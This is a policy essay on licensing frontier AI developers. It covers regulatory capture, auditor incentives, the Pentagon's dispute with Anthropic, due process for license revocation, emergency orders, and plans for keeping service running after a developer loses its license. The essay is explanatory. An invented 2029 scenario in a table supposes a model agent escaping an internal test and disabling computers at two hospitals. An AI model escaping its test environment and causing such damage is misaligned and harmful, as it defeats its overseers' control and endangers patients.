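Most people who understand frontier models well work for the companies that build them, so a regulator has to hire from those companies or rely on what they tell it. Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. Neither move suggests wrongdoing, and the institute could hardly have tested models without people who had industry expertise.

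A regulator with enough money can train and keep its own experts. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act authorized $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's testing office and let it pay technical staff above the usual government scale. The bill introduced in July gave most of the work to a new office and set no budget for it.

Companies can also influence the politicians who write the rules. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the launch of Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favored light regulation. Supporters of stricter rules have money too. Hashim's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* points to an article on donations by Anthropic and OpenAI employees that might help AI safety campaigners in the midterm elections. Donors who disagree about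 regulation can partly offset each other, but a small developer without such backers has little influence on either side.

### Would licensing protect the leading companies?

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, thinks companies would capture a licensing power. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he calls a license an "anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment". Broadcasters originally received licenses to use radio frequencies in return for duties such as fairness and a diversity of voices. Wheeler recounts that the licenses made their holders rich and politically powerful, and that the industry then got many of those duties weakened or removed.

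The comparison with broadcasting overstates the danger for AI. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so a broadcasting license has to shut others out, but a regulator could license every AI developer that met the standard. The cost of meeting it might still keep some developers out. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would add 0.25 percent to the costs of a developer that spends $20 billion and 10 percent to the costs of one that spends $500 million.

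Regulation can favor large companies, as European privacy law did. Garrett Johnson and colleagues (2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15 percent in the week after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. The market for those suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated, and Google's share grew.

Supporters of licensing reply that a threshold can exempt small developers, as the FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending limits would. This works well for start-ups but does less for the company most likely to challenge the leaders, which would cross the threshold just as it became a serious competitor. Duties that grow gradually with a company's size would make that change less abrupt.

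The leading developers' lobbying is hard to interpret. Under Stigler's theory, they should want licensing. Sam Altman did in 2023, but he opposed prior approval two years later. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the California law that regulates it, and praised disclosure over "prescriptive technical mandates". Disclosure adds little work for a company that already publishes safety plans, so the endorsement is consistent with both public spirit and self-interest.

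### Auditors who want to be hired again

Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. According to Stanciuc, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, objected that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The condition on fees would not prevent this, because the developer would still choose whom to hire next time.

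Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy for the same problem in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they added a bonus for accuracy. These changes made auditors 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

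The FRONTIER Act would license AI auditors, which would set a minimum standard and let the state remove auditors who fall below it, but would not change who picks them. Arthur Andersen was fully licensed when it approved Enron's accounts. The threat of removal would also be weakest in the early years. An analysis for the California State Assembly called AI auditing a "nascent industry" that needed time to meet the demand from the yearly audits proposed in a draft of SB 53. If only two or three auditors had licenses, revoking one might leave developers with nobody to check them.

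A proposal in Massachusetts would have developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Each round of hiring would give a developer a chance to drop a strict evaluator. The Gujarat results suggest that a regulator should assign the evaluators and collect the fees itself, as well as license them. Rechecking their work would be harder for AI than for smoke, because experts often disagree about how dangerous a model is.

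### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

The best-documented dispute over political abuse in AI concerns a government contract. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used Anthropic's Claude under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes, and on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

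Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. The formal label followed on March 3. Anthropic estimated that these measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

The department relied on two statutes with different procedures for court challenges, so Anthropic sued twice. Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for the company in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the government under the broader statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

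| Question | California court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the statute cover Anthropic? | No, because nothing suggested that it would sabotage its models | Yes, because it shapes how Claude behaves, and its motives don't matter |
| Was the government punishing speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes, because nothing was urgent | No, the need for speed justified a hearing afterward |

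Lin had strong evidence that the stated reasons were a pretext. The whole justification was a four-page memo that an official produced one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The day after the department finalized the label, the same official emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a new contract. After Anthropic explained that it had no access to models the department was running, the government stopped claiming that the company could shut Claude off during a military operation.

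The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the government. In April it refused to suspend the label, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against a military's needs in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a later hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

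Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

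The government had a reasonable interest in software its army could rely on, and even Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier. The dispute was over whether it could also punish the supplier it rejected. The power to revoke a developer license would allow far more severe punishment, since Anthropic could lose every customer instead of only its government business. Officials could also use the license to weaken safety, by threatening to revoke it unless the company dropped its own limits on surveillance or weapons.

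### ABC's television licenses

Broadcasters already hold licenses that a hostile government can threaten. In April 2026 President Trump and his wife called on ABC to fire the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel. The next day the FCC ordered eight ABC-owned stations to apply early for renewal, the first such demand on a major broadcaster in 50 years, according to Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026). CBS News' *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals* reports that the licenses still had two to five years to run. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, said the review had nothing to do with Kimmel and attributed it to an investigation of diversity programs at Disney, ABC's owner, and to the company's evasive response to a request for documents.

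Disney and ABC sued in August. Carr responded that they had sued too early and in the wrong court because the FCC had made no decision about the renewals (Hearn, 2026, *Disney Is Fighting FCC 'At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court'*). ABC argued that avoiding the courts was part of the FCC's plan (Katz, 2026, *ABC Says FCC Used License Renewals to Retaliate Against Disney*). Its lawyer told a judge that the network had to wait with its "head on a guillotine" (CBS News, *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review*).

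Courts normally review only an agency's final decisions. An official who wants to pressure a company may therefore prefer to leave a license review unfinished, because the company has to pay lawyers and worry about its license but has no decision to appeal. In 1972 Richard Nixon told aides that the *Washington Post* would have trouble renewing its television licenses, and some of his supporters then challenged the licenses of its Florida stations. The *Post* kept them, but its share price fell by about half. Fixed review dates protect license holders from this kind of pressure only if the regulator can't bring the dates forward.

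### Secret conditions on new models

The Center for American Progress fears similar abuses under the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models. Officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers before clearing its release. They could give the Republican National Committee early access as a "trusted partner" before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor, perhaps one in which his family had invested.

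These examples are hypothetical, and the Center is a political opponent of the administration. But outsiders would have trouble detecting such a deal while the framework stays secret. The Center would still let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overrule the decision.

### Notice, written reasons and a chance to comply

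Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act already gives license holders some protection. Before revoking or suspending a license, an agency must give the holder written notice of the alleged violation and a chance to show or achieve compliance. The agency can skip these steps if the violation was willful, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". An AI regulator could invoke safety in almost any serious case, so the section would mainly protect developers from sudden action over smaller breaches. Anthropic couldn't rely on the section in June 2026, because Fable had no license.

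The same section also makes non-renewal a weaker threat. If a company applies for renewal on time, its old license stays in force until the agency decides, so a developer's license would not lapse because officials did nothing. RKO General kept broadcasting for years while its renewals were in dispute. Congress could write a different rule for AI, but a company could then lose its license because of a backlog.

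The Constitution also guarantees companies a fair procedure. Judges decide how much of a hearing that requires by weighing the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden on the government. Lin thought an early hearing would have helped the Pentagon, because Anthropic could have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding of how Claude works. Written reasons also help judges notice when officials change their explanation, as Lin noticed with the claim about shutting Claude off.

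The D.C. Circuit found that skipping the early notice had done no harm, because Anthropic had since argued its case to the department and lost. If courts accept that reasoning, an agency risks little by acting first and explaining later. A licensing law could prevent this by canceling any order issued without the required notice.

### Independent officials and published decisions

Congress could give the officials who decide on licenses fixed terms, so that a president can't replace them for refusing to punish an enemy. The original FRONTIER Act would instead have the commerce secretary appoint the under secretary in charge of AI security, with no fixed term and no Senate vote. But fixed terms offer only limited protection. FCC commissioners serve five-year terms, and the agency still ordered the ABC review. In 2025 the Supreme Court also let President Trump keep members of two independent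 boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals, although the law allowed him to remove them only for cause.

Independence from the president can also make capture worse if the agency depends on the industry for information and political support. Publishing the agency's decisions helps against both capture and political abuse. Rivals could see whether the agency had treated a favored company more gently, and voters could see whether it had demanded political changes to a model. Publication need not delay an order. Because the details of a flaw would help attackers, the agency might have to withhold them until the developer had fixed the flaw, but it could show them to a judge immediately.

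### Does the state have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property. A license usually doesn't count as property for this purpose, even though its holder has a right to a hearing. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), the government took a ranch whose owners also had permits to graze cattle on federal land. The Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for the value those revocable permits added to the ranch. A developer that lost its license would keep its chips and buildings, so it would struggle to show that the government had taken them.

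A government that promises a company certain regulatory treatment by contract may owe damages if it later changes the rules. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting them count an accounting asset called goodwill toward the capital they had to hold. Congress ended the practice in 1989, which left some of the banks short of the required capital. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the rules but that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. One of the banks, Glendale Federal, eventually won about $381 million.

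A government could create the same problem with AI if it promised a developer stable rules in return for building data centers or sharing models with the military. The simplest way to avoid this is to state in the license that it is not a contract and that Congress may change its terms, much as nineteenth-century legislatures did with reservation clauses. That would make it easier for regulators to revoke a license, whether they are acting carefully or vindictively.

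### A court petition or an emergency order?

Prior notice, hearings and court approval all give a dangerous model more time to do harm. Anthropic's draft would still require a judge's approval before the government acts, while the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act at once and put off ordinary court review for up to 45 days.

The better choice depends on how likely the danger is to be real and how long a mistaken order would last. As an example with invented figures, suppose a judge needs five days to rule and always gets it right. A dangerous model causes $200 million of harm each day it stays online, and a needless shutdown costs $20 million a day.

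- **Petition first.** If the model is dangerous, the delay costs 5 × $200 million = $1 billion. If it is safe, nobody loses anything.
- **Order first.** If the model is dangerous, the order prevents the harm. If it is safe, a 45-day shutdown costs 45 × $20 million = $900 million.

With these numbers, acting first is better only if there is more than a 47 percent chance that the model is dangerous (900 ÷ 1,900). If the order expired after ten days unless a judge confirmed it, a mistake would cost only $200 million, and the threshold would fall to 17 percent (200 ÷ 1,200).

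If the possible harm were $10 billion a day, acting first would be worthwhile at odds of about 2 percent, even if the order lasted 45 days. This is a good argument for emergency powers, but it also gives an official with other motives a reason to describe every danger as a catastrophe. Requiring a judge to confirm the order soon after it is issued would limit that abuse without delaying the order. Similarly, American courts can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days.

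Judges would sometimes make mistakes, and some would defer to officials on a technology the judges don't understand, as the D.C. Circuit did. But under a ten-day rule, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge its evidence against Fable by June 22, eight days before it lifted the controls.

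## What would happen to users, staff and models after a revocation?

If a frontier developer lost its license, many of its customers could keep their service only if someone had decided in advance who would run it. Britain has such arrangements for trains and water, and the United States has one for banks. Under each, a failing company's owners or managers can be removed while its staff keep serving customers. A frontier developer would be harder to take over, mainly because its staff can easily find other jobs and its most valuable asset, the model weights, is a file.

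### Replacing a rail operator in nineteen days

Until recently, private companies ran most of Britain's passenger trains under fixed-term contracts called franchises. If a franchise ends and no new operator is ready, the law requires the transport secretary to keep the trains running, unless passengers have adequate alternatives by rail. The government does this through a company it owns, long known as the operator of last resort.

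On January 29, Shapps announced in *A Passenger Focused Railway* (2020) that this company would take over Northern, a large regional network, on March 1. Arriva, the private operator, had been due to keep the franchise until March 2025 (AOL, *Government to put Northern rail services into public ownership*, 2020), but it was running out of money. Staff moved to the public company on their existing terms, and tickets stayed valid.

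Southeastern, which runs commuter trains into London, lost its operator because the operator had failed to declare more than £25 million that it owed the government, according to *Government takes over running of LSER services* (2021). The Department for Transport's *Notice in accordance with section 57C of the Railways Act 1993* (2022) describes deliberate concealment and a pattern of similar conduct that lasted more than 13 years. This was strictly a non-renewal, since the transport secretary refused the operator a new contract on September 28, 2021 and the old one ran out nineteen days later. Fares and timetables did not change. Railway-News' *LSER issued with 23.5 million penalty over breach of contract* reports that the government imposed a £23.5 million penalty and set about recovering another £64 million. The operator's owners kept their other, larger franchise.

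The public company could do this with about a dozen people at its head office because most of the railway stayed in place. A public body already owned the track, and the drivers, station staff and local managers transferred with the franchise. Robin Gisby, the company's chief executive, told the Transport Committee (*Work of the Operator of Last Resort*, 2023) that his team foresaw one operator's failure by dividing the money the operator had put up as a guarantee by its monthly cash losses. After a takeover, the team had to separate payroll, engineering and other functions from the old owner. Gisby thought it would be "tough to do it overnight".

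Handing over a train operator costs far less than running its trains. Lightwood (2025), in *Train Operating Companies*, put the cost of preparation and financial checks at £1 million to £1.5 million for each operator. DfT Operator's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) shows subsidies of £695.0 million for Northern and £367.9 million for Southeastern in 2025–26, but private operators had needed subsidies too.

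Service continued in both cases, though it didn't quickly become good. Northern canceled 8 percent of its trains in 2024–25, its fifth year in public hands, up from 7.2 percent the year before, according to City AM's *Northern*. DfT Operator, which must count cancellations differently, reports 5.8 percent for the same year and 3.5 percent the year after. Public operation also lasted longer than planned. In 2021 the government promised to return Southeastern to a private company but never did, and it is now moving the remaining franchises it manages into public ownership.

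### A failed bank over a weekend

American bank regulators work faster because frightened depositors can empty a bank in a day. On March 9, 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank.

1. On March 10, California's regulator closed the bank and put the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in charge.
2. Over the weekend, the FDIC looked for a buyer and found none it would accept. It moved the deposits into a temporary "bridge bank", which opened that Monday.
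3. The FDIC offered staff 45 days' work at one and a half times their usual pay. By law, suppliers could not cancel contracts merely because the bank had failed.
4. Seventeen days after the closure, the branches reopened under a new owner, First Citizens Bank.

Customers kept all their money, including deposits above the insured limit, and shareholders lost their entire investment. The FDIC first estimated the cost at about $20 billion, which other banks had to cover through their insurance premiums.

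Since the 2008 financial crisis, the largest US banks have had to file plans for their own failure, known as living wills. Regulators can reject a plan and restrict the bank until it writes a better one. In 2016 they rejected plans from five of the eight largest banks. When Wells Fargo failed to correct its plan, regulators barred it for several months from setting up new foreign banks or buying non-bank companies.

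But officials may not dare to use a plan. Credit Suisse had one when it neared collapse in March 2023, but the Swiss government arranged a takeover by UBS instead because it feared that following the plan would set off a wider crisis. Writing a living will is still useful preparation, since the bank has to find out which of its parts depend on one another.

### Thames Water and the missing trigger

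Households in England can't choose their water company, so a failed company's pipes have to stay in use. Under special administration, the High Court appoints someone to run the company while it restructures and looks for buyers. The EFRA Committee, a group of MPs who oversee environmental policy, explains in *Reject Thames Water investors* (2026) that the court can do this if the company is insolvent or isn't carrying out its basic functions.

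Thames Water has 16 million customers and about £20 billion of debt, and its shareholders have abandoned it. In January 2026, a minister told the Commons that the government would not hesitate to seek special administration if the company became insolvent, and that this would cause no extra disruption to supply (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But by August, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had paused plans for special administration, according to *Burnham shelves Thames Water administration plans over costs* (Armstrong, 2026). Thames Water had put the cost to the government at more than £2 billion, and the advisory firm Teneo had estimated £4.1 billion for 18 months. That is roughly £125 to £255 per customer, though a later sale might recover some of it.

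Thames Water's senior creditors want to take it over instead. On December 1 they offered £3.5 billion of new equity, a write-off of £6.4 billion of debt and a "golden share" that would give the government a veto over some decisions (Reuters, 2026, *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid*). The board recommended the plan to Ofwat, the water regulator, which had not yet decided as of December 2 (Wraight, 2026, *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat*). The creditors have also agreed to let the company repay debts due in 2027 as late as March 2028, if a court approves at a hearing on January 13 (Wraight, 2026, *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors*). Thames Water therefore still has its license and still supplies water.

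A similar regime has worked in the energy market. Bulb, a supplier with about 1.5 million customers, entered special administration in November 2021. It kept supplying them with gas and electricity for 13 months, until Octopus Energy took them on, but the government had to lend Bulb billions of pounds to buy energy.

The EFRA Committee found that the rules on poor performance are so vague that using them would risk a legal battle, which leaves insolvency as the only credible trigger. This gap would matter more in AI, because a careless developer might be very rich. A licensing law would have to let a court appoint a supervisor for safety failures alone, such as losing control of model weights, defying a suspension or missing a deadline to fix a serious fault.

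### How many customers would need help?

Most people who use a chatbot could switch to another the same day, much as most of Anthropic's customers went back to older tools in June 2026. A continuity duty could follow the railway law and apply only where users have no adequate alternative. It would cover a hospital whose software works with only one tested model, but not a student writing an essay.

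The best figures on dependence are from 2025, and the market has grown since. In October 2025, OpenAI said 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40 percent of what companies spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. If spending is roughly proportional to computing power, the other providers would have to serve about two-thirds more business customers to replace Anthropic (40 ÷ 60).

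Companies could switch to another provider after a revocation, but few had done so recently. In a Menlo survey from mid-2025, 11 percent of the teams building on AI models had changed providers in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that 37 percent of the large companies it surveyed used five or more models. An engineer may be able to redirect a program to another model in an afternoon, but checking that a long chain of automated steps still gives safe answers could take weeks. Andreessen Horowitz reported that such chains were making companies more reluctant to switch.

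### Weights, staff and data centers

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it releases for as long as the company exists. If a revocation closed the company, that promise would end and someone else would need to keep the weights. Deleting them is an alternative, but it can't be undone, and investigators may need the model to learn what went wrong.

A custodian could keep an encrypted copy of the model and split the key among the developer, the regulator and a court-appointed trustee, so that any two of them could open it. The developer then couldn't restart the model alone or block an investigation. Splitting the key protects only the stored copy, because a model must be decrypted to run. The law should also forbid the custodian to use the model, since a government with unrestricted access to a confiscated hacking model might be more dangerous than the company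 that lost it.

**Staff.** AI engineers can join a competitor within days, whereas train drivers can't easily move to another railway in the same town. Losing the people who guard the weights and monitor for misuse would do the most harm. The FDIC's extra pay for staff at failed banks is a useful model, but it would have to last for months. The law could also require the developer to set the money aside in advance, where creditors can't reach it.

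Frontier developers sign very large contracts for computing power, and a developer barred from training would still owe rent on the chips it had trained with. Sam Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

Suppose the developer earns $2 billion a month from customers, spends $1 billion serving them and owes $1.5 billion for training capacity. It loses $500 million a month. Renting two-thirds of that capacity to others at cost would bring in $1 billion a month and turn the loss into a $500 million profit. Its rivals are the obvious tenants, since they would need more chips to serve the customers who left. The license should therefore require data-center contracts that a supervisor can transfer and that don't allow the data-center owners to cancel because of a revocation.

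All of this could go into a living will for AI developers, which would list the critical customers, the older model ready to replace each current one, every place that holds a copy of the weights, and the staff needed to protect those copies. Regulators could test the plan by having the developer switch a sample of willing customers to the older models for a day.

### Four ways it could end

| Outcome | Who serves customers | When it fits | Main weakness |
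|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an older model | The same developer | One model is dangerous | Does nothing about a careless company |
| Supervised operation | The same staff under an outside manager | The managers are the problem | Staff may leave, and the state may get stuck with the job |
| Forced sale | A new owner | The service is sound and a safe buyer exists | Leaves fewer developers |
| Closure | Rivals, if they have room | Nobody can run the models safely | Stranded customers; the weights still need guarding |

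Going back to an older model is the quickest option. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's older models with GPT-5, then restored GPT-4o to paying users within days of their complaints. A developer can do this only if it has kept the old weights and enough chips to run them, and if the older model doesn't share the fault that led to the revocation.

A forced sale appeals to governments because customers keep their service and the state gets rid of a bad owner. But the few companies that could afford a frontier developer are mostly its competitors or its cloud providers, so each sale would make the next revocation harder. Buyers also have bargaining power. Thames Water's creditors have asked for relief from fines as part of their offer, and a buyer of an AI developer might likewise demand looser safety conditions. A sale should also exclude any model too dangerous to run, because a change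 of owner would not remove the danger.

Shareholders would resist a sale less if they kept some of the proceeds, as the chartered companies' shareholders did when the companies gave up their powers. But a generous payment would weaken the deterrent. A reasonable compromise is to pay shareholders for the chips, buildings and customer contracts, minus penalties and the cost of supervision, but nothing for the license.

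For a company with serious management failures, supervised operation is probably the best first step, because the regulator can still choose any of the other outcomes later. It needs a time limit, though, because otherwise it could continue for years, as public operation of the railways has.

### One case from incident to transfer

This invented case assumes that a licensing law is in force by 2029 and that the developer's newest model is called Model 5.

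| Date in 2029 | What happens | Who serves customers | How the company could end the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 5 | A Model 5 agent escapes an internal test and disables computers at two hospitals | The developer, with Model 5 | No process has begun |
| March 7 | Inspectors secure the weights, and the regulator suspends Model 5, including internal use | The developer, with Model 4 | Show that it has fixed its test environment |
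| March 17 | A judge confirms the suspension | The same | Fix the fault or win an appeal |
| April 10 | Inspectors find that managers ignored two warnings; the regulator freezes new training | The same | Replace those managers and pass an inspection within 60 days |
| June 9 | The company misses the deadline, and a court appoints a supervisor | The supervisor, with Model 4 | Pass a later inspection |
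| September 7 | After a hearing, the regulator revokes the license with 90 days' notice | The same | Win an appeal |
| December 6 | Two buyers take over the customers, staff and data centers | The buyers | None |

If no acceptable buyer came forward by December, the supervisor would close the service and help critical customers move first. In either case, a custodian would keep the sealed weights of Model 5.

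The company has several chances to recover, and a regulator could plausibly take each new step. Suspending Model 5 harms few customers because Model 4 is ready, and the training freeze harms none immediately. By the time the regulator considers revocation, the supervisor has had three months to find buyers and move critical users. In the earlier credibility model, this preparation reduces the loss to users before the state has to decide.

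Over nine months, however, Model 4 would fall behind its competitors, customers would gradually leave, and the business would be worth less to a buyer each month. This decline would give managers a strong reason to settle early, but it could also leave the supervisor with nothing to sell. If inspectors found in March that the company was hiding copies of the weights, the regulator would have to skip several steps and act as quickly as the FDIC does.

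### Licensing companies that already exist

A new law would have to deal with developers that are already training and selling models. If it required a license from the first day, every frontier model would immediately become illegal, and the regulator would have to approve them all in a hurry.

**Grandfathering** lets existing products continue without review. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 did this for about 62,000 chemicals. By the time Congress rewrote the law in 2016, regulators had required testing of only about 200 of them and restricted five. AI models go out of date much faster than chemicals, so grandfathering a single model would do less lasting harm, but grandfathering a company would exempt the developers that the law is meant to control.

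**A deadline** gives everyone time to comply. The EU's AI Act gave developers two more years for models that were on sale before August 2, 2025. A deadline is simple, but the threat of revocation is weak if all the leading developers miss it, since the regulator can hardly shut down the whole industry.

**Provisional licenses** put existing companies under the regulator's authority immediately, before it has assessed them. When Britain's FCA took over consumer credit in 2014, it gave about 50,000 firms interim permission and told each when to apply for full permission. Firms that didn't apply lost their interim permission, and many payday lenders left the market. An AI regulator could review applications far more quickly because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Provisional licenses look like the best choice if they carry real conditions from the start and expire on different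 dates.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, a fairly normal delay for a new regulator. The regulator has to hire experts, write standards and find auditors, and if rushed, it might approve everything or rely on the companies' own tests.

But AI can change a great deal in 18 months. If the computing power used in the largest training runs keeps growing fourfold a year, it will increase eightfold in that time. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic on well-specified tasks, 18 months would bring as much progress as three years used to. A law passed in December 2024 with an 18-month delay would have taken effect in June 2026, the month the Commerce Department improvised with export controls.

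The delay is reasonable for detailed technical standards, which would be out of date if officials wrote them too early, but not for duties that need little new science. Developers could register, report incidents and let inspectors check their security within weeks of the law's passage, and the government could have emergency powers at once. Continuity plans could follow within six months. If the regulator revoked a developer's license before the developer had filed a plan, it would do so without knowing which hospitals depend on the developer or where the developer keeps its weights.
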